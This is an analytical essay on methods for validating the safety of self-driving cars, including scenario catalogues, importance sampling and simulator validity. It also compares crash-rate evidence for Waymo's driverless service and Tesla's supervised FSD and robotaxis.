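*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo built its scenario catalogue. Experts combined types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict or lay outside the operating domain. They checked the list against American crash databases. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, and many minor crashes go unreported, so Waymo also added video of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, and recordings from its own cars.

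When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Crowds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Waymo's engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, leaves a crosswalk on a scooter, or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

Waymo checked the catalogue against 419 collisions from simulations of what the car would have done if its operator had not taken over. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, another vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that nobody had anticipated. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but a risk sum based on the earlier catalogue would have left out all 106 collisions. Engineers could consider the expanded catalogue good enough only if it failed to cover a much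 smaller share of the next few hundred events.

An automated search can find failures that experts would probably not list. Liu and colleagues let Autoware drive through randomly varying simulated traffic. Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when an entering car was in one particular position relative to it. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Kusano and colleagues argue that searches that adapt to the car make two releases harder to compare when each has faced different scenarios.

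Developers can use crash data or statistical estimates to argue that their test scenarios cover enough situations. The 14 sets of tests for Autoware cover crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding Michigan county. Those crashes involved human drivers, so the tests can miss faults that human drivers don't have, such as getting stuck in a roundabout. Other methods estimate the probability that a type of scenario is missing from a set of recordings. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no published threshold for how complete a scenario catalogue has to be.

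### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover conflicts that someone else starts and that require urgent action, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo assesses sensor failures separately. It compares its car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the conflict. The model's response time is based on recorded human drivers and depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds. Waymo tests the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result.

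The model represents a driver who is more consistently attentive than any human. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, putting the model in the role of the responding driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. For scenarios involving pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo makes the comparison stricter by giving the model a faster response.

The catalogue for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the car must have no more collisions than the model in any group, and no more collisions with a substantial risk of serious injury. For a child pedestrian, a substantial risk is a predicted probability of at least 1.5%. The same rule applies to all vehicle scenarios combined and to all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The car passed, but Kusano and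 colleagues do not report by how much.

Kusano and colleagues also repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. The results for each group of scenarios usually varied by up to 1.5% of the scenarios in it, which is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370, so a car that passed by one or two collisions might fail on the next run.

The rule can also penalise caution. One release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of pedestrian scenarios because it braked early and hard instead of passing close by. However, the tests do not count the risk that a driver behind hits the braking car.

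These results cannot go directly into the risk sum, because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur and favoured those that distinguish faster from slower responses over those that are easy or impossible. The share of scenarios that end in a collision therefore does not measure collisions per mile. Passing does provide useful evidence about specific behaviour, since it shows that the car compares well with an attentive driver across each group of listed conflicts.

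### Importance sampling

To show with 95% confidence that a car collides in fewer than 0.005% of close cut-ins, as in the invented example, engineers would need 60,000 random cut-ins without a collision. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If f(x) is the probability of case x on the road and g(x) its probability in the test, the estimated collision probability from n tests is

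P ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is extremely close, and the car collides in 10% of those and in no others. The probability of a collision in any one cut-in is therefore 0.01%, so 10,000 random cut-ins would produce one collision on average. Engineers could instead run 1,000 tests and make half of them extremely close. They would see about 50 collisions and weight each by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra close cut-ins. The estimate would then be 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.01%. Random sampling would need about 526,000 tests for the same precision.

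The method works this well only if the engineers know which cases are dangerous. Suppose the car also hits one vehicle in every 5,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it overlooks white trailers. The true probability is then about 0.03%. There is a 90% chance that none of the 500 ordinary tests produces such a collision, in which case the estimate stays near 0.01%. If one does, that collision has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.21%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every one is far too low or far too high.

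The best-known study of this method for automated cars is Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. The researchers extracted 403,581 lane changes from recordings of drivers in Michigan and simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. They compared the distances needed to estimate each rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence:

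| Event | Ordinary driving | Accelerated simulation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (cars come too close) | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 times |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of this reduction. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of about 16. The rest came from leaving out the uneventful miles between lane changes, which any scenario test does. The simulated car was simple, and each cut-in had only three variables. With many variables, choosing a good g is much harder.

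*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports a further improvement for a simplified model of one car following another. Running a hundred times as many tests makes the error almost a hundred times smaller with its version of importance sampling, compared with about ten times smaller with ordinary sampling. In this example, the failures lay in a small region close to the edge of the model's safe region, so a search could concentrate there.

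Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives through a simulated town. At each dangerous moment, their software selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its risky manoeuvres more frequent. The software estimates which manoeuvres are risky by using a model of a human driver in place of the automated car, so the method may rarely test situations that are difficult only for an automated car.

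One study used about 3,500 laps to estimate that Autoware crashes three times per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. It describes its method as faster by "orders of magnitude". But this car would also crash about every 330 miles in ordinary simulated traffic, so the result does not show how well the method would work for a car that crashes once in several hundred thousand miles.

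### Whether the simulator is right

Some scenarios are too dangerous to stage with real vehicles. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Such scenarios can be simulated, but the results are useful only if the simulated vehicles behave like real ones.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy, the part of the system that decides how to drive. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's crash rate almost perfectly. Engineers then install a new policy that, with a probability of one in 100 million, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. That would be ten times the rate Mobileye considers acceptable. A simulator that doesn't model this confusion will miss these crashes, even though its predictions for the old policy were accurate.

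I find this objection convincing for a target of one death per billion hours, but less so for a claim that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out ahead of it. Whether it hits them depends mainly on how quickly it detects them and how hard it brakes, and engineers can check both against track tests. The objection matters most when other people have time to react to the car, as in a merge or at a crowded junction.

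Published comparisons between simulation and reality are still limited. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The difference is only 2%, partly because the researchers adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes so that the crashes would match real statistics. The comparison also covers only how human drivers behave around one another, whereas Mobileye's concern was how they react to an unusual automated car.

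Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, which means it brakes no earlier. These criteria make the simulator less likely to understate the risk of a collision. But the track tests use soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't cover collisions between vehicles, such as those after a cut-in. Even perfect agreement in 70 random scenarios would show with 95% confidence only that simulator and track outcomes differ in fewer than about 4% of cases.

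Waabi's comparison of simulated and real truck paths also has a limit, because a small average difference doesn't guarantee that the simulation predicts the right outcome in a close call. If the simulated car stops 50 centimetres short of the pedestrian, but the real car travels 60 centimetres further than predicted, the real car hits the pedestrian.

Waymo mostly avoids having to invent sensor data by recording it on a test track. Its engineers can then change the positions or speeds of other road users to make a scenario more dangerous. They generate sensor data artificially for scenarios that involve high speeds or vehicles the track lacks, such as trams.

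Learned simulators go further and generate whole scenes. They can offer much more variety, but *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that existing methods may produce drivers who are constantly aggressive, never brake in an emergency or move in physically implausible ways. If simulated drivers never brake, the estimated crash rate will be too high, and engineers may make the car overcautious in response. The paper's method guides generation with real crashes that resemble the current scene.

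The opposite error is harder to notice. If engineers train the simulator and the driving model on the same fleet's recordings, both may lack the same rare events. The car would then do well in every generated world and still be unprepared for those events on the road.

### What a modular stack adds

Scenario tests require only the vehicle's inputs and how it drives, so they work for both modular and end-to-end systems. The main difference is that the simulator must produce realistic images and other sensor data for an end-to-end model, whereas a separate planner needs only a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

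Liu and colleagues used this shortcut and gave Autoware the true position of every object, so perception errors did not cause its crashes. They could also trace some faults to a particular part. In one case, the car stopped at a green light because its prediction part did not account for a crossing car's red light.

Testing the planner without sensor data covers only part of the system. Kusano and colleagues insist on realistic sensor data because perception noise can affect how the car responds in an emergency. A modular developer can run millions of inexpensive planner tests and use them to choose which scenarios to repeat with sensor data, but still needs tests of the complete system to support a claim about the vehicle.

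### Which savings are justified

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* assesses ten ways to reduce road testing and finds that none can fully replace it. The paper describes its ratings as subjective. The table shows them for six of the ten.

| Method | Threats to validity | Gaps before it is ready to use |
|---|---|---|
| Counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Low to moderate | None |
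| Evaluating results continuously during a test | Moderate | None |
| Scenario-based testing | Moderate | Some |
| Extrapolating from near misses | Low to serious | Some |
| Adapting old recordings to new sensors | Moderate | Major |
| Driving on deliberately difficult routes | Serious | Major |

Of the ways to reduce test mileage, counting hazardous behaviour instead of collisions is the easiest to justify. If one needless emergency stop in 50 leads to a rear-end collision, a developer can allow 50 times as many stops as collisions and needs about a fiftieth of the distance to test whether the car meets the limit. The developer has to measure that fraction for the actual car and the traffic it drives in, because a harder stop may be more likely to cause a collision.

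Continuous evaluation lets engineers keep testing after a failure, under rules they set in advance, without starting again. It rarely shortens the minimum distance. At 99% confidence, it could shorten it only if the test also rejected more than 92% of the systems it should accept.

Estimates extrapolated from near misses have matched crash statistics with much less driving than a direct test needs, but they depend heavily on how researchers define a near miss. The method also assumes that an automated car's crashes are extreme versions of its near misses. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have had no near misses beforehand.

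Developers could adapt recordings instead of collecting new data for every vehicle model, but the review found no published method for showing that the adapted data are equivalent. Choosing difficult routes is importance sampling on real roads. The review found no one who had calculated the necessary weights, because a route has so many relevant features.

I think the saving from scenario-based testing is justified when the claim concerns a situation that engineers can describe and reproduce, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and they have checked the simulator for that situation. It is also justified for comparing two releases. A claim about the total crash rate needs evidence that the scenario catalogue is nearly complete, which engineers can get only by continuing to drive on roads and counting the situations they had not listed.

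## Waymo's readiness argument and Tesla's crash-rate reporting

Before deploying new software, Waymo considers how often its engineers still discover dangerous situations that were missing from their list. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of one of Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria. Tesla's public argument relies mainly on crash rates, and nearly all the miles used to calculate them were driven with a human supervisor at the wheel.

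### Twelve acceptance criteria

Waymo divides hazards into three layers. The architectural layer covers the base vehicle, the sensors, the computers and their interfaces. The behavioural layer covers how the car drives. The operational layer covers running the service, including maintenance, remote assistance and contact with passengers.

Each criterion applies to one or more layers. The table instead sorts the criteria by the type of evidence they mainly use.

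| Main evidence | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Causes of hazards in subsystems, openings for attackers, and whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Scenarios | Collision avoidance testing; high-severity assessment | Conflicts that other road users start, and situations likely to cause serious injury |
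| Simulated and real driving | Predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users | Expected rates of crashes, blocked traffic and broken rules, and behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Software bugs, gaps in the requirements, and new hazards that appear in service |

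Some criteria use several types. For traffic rules, Waymo first tests groups of scenarios and then estimates how often the car breaks the most important rules, per mile or per encounter.

Waymo estimates its crash rate under the criterion on predicted collision risk. It combines real collisions with simulations of how other events could have ended, then compares the result with human drivers at each level of severity. It does not calculate a crash rate from its component evidence. For the system safety criterion, engineers estimate how likely each cause of a hazard is and how badly it could hurt someone, then add safeguards wherever the risk exceeds a target. Favarò and colleagues write that risks from such different sources cannot currently be combined into a single number.

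Even a developer with readable intermediate outputs relies on whole-system evidence for its crash rate. Waymo's readiness criteria don't assume a particular architecture, so the developer of a pure end-to-end model could adopt most of them unchanged. It would have difficulty with the system safety criterion, because engineers meet it by tracing hazards to subsystems.

### Who approves a release

Each method has an owner at Waymo who recommends targets and later reports how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision. The Board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax a target after a release has missed it.

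The Board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, introducing the software gradually, or limiting how many miles the fleet may drive in each city. If a release unexpectedly had twice the human rate of injury crashes, it would cause about four more injury crashes than human drivers over a limit of one million miles.

No criterion automatically overrides the others. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator rarely shows that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Waymo's own staff make the overall judgement, which is qualitative. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

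The paper contains no targets or results, and one criterion's threshold is given only as "X%". Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree on metrics before minimum values. Waymo has published a pass rule for its collision avoidance tests, but Favarò and colleagues do not report how many releases have failed the review or how narrowly others have passed.

They also leave out the crash rates that Waymo predicted. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the company's road record as a check on its predictions. Outsiders can compare that record with human drivers' record, but they can't check the predictions without seeing them.

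### Waymo's road record

Waymo's latest update, in September 2026, covers 270 million driverless miles. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

In June, Waymo published crash results by severity for 220 million miles, up to the end of March. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

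The 94% reduction is based on very few crashes. According to Waymo, its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance could plausibly record three. The 95% interval for the reduction is therefore about 82% to 99%, even if the estimated human rate is exactly right.

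The human benchmark on Waymo's safety page covers surface streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

### The IIHS study

Waymo produced those figures itself. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison using a different method.

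Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and decided that 78% were too minor. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

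Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers considered reportable. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents would have given 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate, but would have compared scraped bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report. Leaving out the cases they marked "maybe" would have given 0.5 per million miles. The incident reports support the researchers' judgement, since they mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes classed as reportable but only 16% of those classed as too minor.

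Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from Waymo's total. This is one reason why the human injury-crash rate is 3.77 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark but 1.49 in the IIHS study. With both methods, Waymo's rate is just over 80% lower than the human rate, so differences in reporting are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

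The results varied between cities:

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

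Waymo's Austin rate is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. In the other cities, Waymo's rate varies much less than the human rate, which is almost twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Most of the variation in Waymo's advantage therefore comes from the human figures. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this variation may reflect inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable to the police. The damage threshold was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. The San Francisco comparison also includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area.

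Waymo's miles were also distributed differently among the four cities than human drivers' miles, but this hardly affects the overall result. If human drivers had divided their miles as Waymo did, their crash rate would have been 3.84 per million, and Waymo's would have been 67% lower instead of 68%.

The types of road within each city may matter more. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Correcting for this would require mileage for each speed limit, which the researchers did not have. Fewer people were also at risk of injury because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty.

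The study was too small to assess some types of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's much larger record from 2026 shows a clear reduction in injury crashes with cyclists.

Streetsblog USA also criticised the human benchmark as far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe", because the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, since other operators publish little or no mileage data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

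### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's system for private owners is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible.

In February 2026, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles. By July, according to the accessory seller EVANNEX, Tesla's U.S. figure was one per 5.5 million miles, compared with one per 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas.

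Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for approval in Europe, explains what these figures count. A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. It is minor if no such restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Tesla counts FSD as active if it was on at any point in the five seconds before the collision, so a crash still counts as an FSD crash if the driver takes over at the last moment. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

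This definition can miss serious injuries outside the car. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 40 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1.5 km/h. The pedestrian could die without Tesla recording even a minor collision. Tesla acknowledges in its methodology that some fatal crashes involve no airbag deployment. Federal reports do include crashes of this type. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026 in which a Tesla was using FSD or its older Autopilot system, four of them fatal. Calculating a crash rate from those counts would require the corresponding mileage.

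Tesla's European evidence also contains the most detailed comparison with manual driving, covering North America from January to October 2025. The manually driven cars in this comparison had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
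|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower (34% to 54%) |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower (55% to 78%) |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower (41% to 57%) |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower (21% to 55%) |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

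The overall difference of 61% is larger than the difference on three of the four road types because FSD drives a larger share of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer.

Suppose two fleets each have one crash per million miles on motorways and four per million in cities. The first fleet does 90% of its driving on motorways, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. The second splits its driving equally between the two, so its rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. The first fleet's overall rate is 48% lower, although the fleets are equally safe on both types of road.

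Road type explains only part of the difference in Tesla's figures. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, its crash rate would still have been about 48% lower than theirs, instead of 61% lower.

A change in road mix can also make a system look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. At the 2025 crash rates, this shift alone would raise FSD's overall rate by about 7%. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, but a fair test would compare crash rates separately for each road type.

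Tesla does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving situation, and it warns against treating the differences in crash rates as causal. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy snow, Tesla counts any crash more than five seconds later as a manual-driving crash.

The age and equipment of the cars matter too. Among manually driven Teslas, older cars without active safety features had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, more than twice the rate of cars with those features. Tesla limits its FSD figures to cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer but does not describe a similar limit for the manual group, so the comparison between FSD and manual driving may still favour FSD.

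How much safer FSD looks depends heavily on the comparison group. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports Tesla's estimate of the American average as one major collision per 660,000 miles. FSD looks eight times safer than that average, but only 2.4 times safer than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

Tesla calculates the American average from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, and it counts every vehicle involved. Some of those vehicles had no airbag deployment, and Tesla would not count their crashes as major collisions in its own data. On the other hand, the government data leave out crashes not reported to the police. Tesla acknowledges these limits and calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct.

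In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman objects to Tesla's claims partly because of the age of the average American car, and writes that they have so many holes that "we can conclude nothing useful". A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office also questions whether Tesla has rigorous data to support them. Koopman's verdict is reasonable for the comparison with the national average, but too harsh for the later comparison by road type, where the reductions are too large to be chance, although their cause is uncertain.

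Vehicle age may also affect Waymo's comparison. Its human benchmark is 1.61 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.75 major collisions per million miles off highways. An 82% reduction from Waymo's benchmark gives 0.29, about 62% below the Tesla figure. The comparison is rough because the streets and crash definitions differ, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage over drivers of modern cars is smaller than 82%.

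Human supervision is the most important difference between Tesla's record and Waymo's. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and the driver corrects 99.8% of these mistakes. The car then crashes once every 5 million miles, close to FSD's reported rate. Without the driver, it would crash 500 times as often. A system that needed no corrections could have the same supervised record, so the record cannot show how either system would perform without a driver.

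Tesla says that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would be a mistake, because driver monitoring and education are part of its safety design. This argument is sensible for a supervised product, but it also means that the crash rate measures the driver and the system together.

### What else Tesla has disclosed

Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries and recorded no collision caused by its performance. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about two major or minor collisions per million miles. At that rate, a system would have about a 20% chance of driving 793,000 miles without a collision, even without a trained engineer ready to intervene.

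Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. These drives included more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and crosswalks. Tesla reports an overall pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, failing about 77. Because the tests cover named tasks under recorded conditions, they give better evidence about specific behaviour than a fleet's crash rate does, although the drives still had a supervisor.

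Tesla also audited the collision data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, over several months. By late July 2026, FSD had approval in five European countries. EVANNEX reports that FSD then drove 41.9 million kilometres on European highways without a collision, while manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres. At that rate, manually driven Teslas would have about 8.6 collisions over the distance FSD drove.

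The seller describes this as 8.5 times safer, but a record with no collisions does not give an exact ratio. By the rule of three, FSD's rate is at most about a third of the manual rate, with 95% confidence. This bound also assumes that the driving conditions were comparable.

Tesla gave regulators further documents, including a report on driver monitoring, and its engineers test new software in a learned simulator, so it may have much more evidence than it has published. A lack of published results doesn't mean that Tesla hasn't tested something, but outsiders can't use unpublished tests to support a safety claim.

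### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless taxis need a separate assessment because nobody at the wheel corrects their mistakes. Tesla's AI chief said in July that they had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). "Notable" is not a standard crash category. Even if it covers every injury, a fleet that crashed at Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers would have a 24% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, and a 54% chance of doing so without an airbag crash.

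In February, Fortune (2026) reported a much worse record, with Tesla's robotaxis crashing four to eight times as often as human drivers. Such estimates depend on which crashes get reported. Teoh and colleagues found that most reported crashes of automated vehicles were too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Motorhead wrote in November that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than mileage and that the latest crash data included five interventions by remote operators. Such interventions make it harder to claim that the software was driving alone.

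### School buses and the crash rate

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses after a change to their prediction software. The same problem led to the December recall. Waymo's crash record through the end of 2025 covers this whole period and still shows fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles and encounters a stopped school bus every 20,000 miles, or 2,500 times. If it illegally passes 1% of them, it commits 25 violations. If a child is in the car's path in 1% of those cases, the expected number of children hit is 0.25, and there is a 78% chance that the fleet hits none. The fleet's injury rate could look excellent even though its behaviour around school buses was unacceptable.

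Measuring this behaviour requires counting the stopped buses that the cars encountered, not the miles they drove. Waymo's criterion for traffic rules allows success rates to be measured per encounter, yet the faulty change still reached the fleet. Without the targets and test results, outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed the interaction or the company accepted too many violations. Monitoring after release, which is part of the field safety criterion, found the problem.

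Waymo's criterion on impeded progress covers delays to emergency services, which also rarely show up in crash rates. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a Verge article reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026).

### Before and after release

Before a release, Waymo's published argument supports the claim that the company has a process for finding hazards in parts, scenarios and whole drives, setting targets in advance and restricting a deployment if necessary. This is useful because a regulator could request the results for each criterion. But the public still has to take Waymo's word that a particular release met its targets.

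Waymo's record after release is strong evidence that its service has reduced injury crashes on surface streets, especially because the IIHS study found a similar reduction with a different method. However, the record combines many software versions, so it does not establish how safe the newest one is.

The comparison by road type supports the claim that drivers using Tesla's supervised FSD have fewer airbag crashes per mile than people driving Teslas manually. It remains unclear how much of that difference is due to FSD.

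Tesla could strengthen its case for a driverless release by publishing how often supervisors intervened, along with simulations of what would have happened if they had not. Waymo uses similar simulations to predict its collision risk. Once the robotaxis are in service, Tesla would need about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that their injury-crash rate is lower than Waymo's human benchmark. The 380,000 miles it reported in July are less than half of that.
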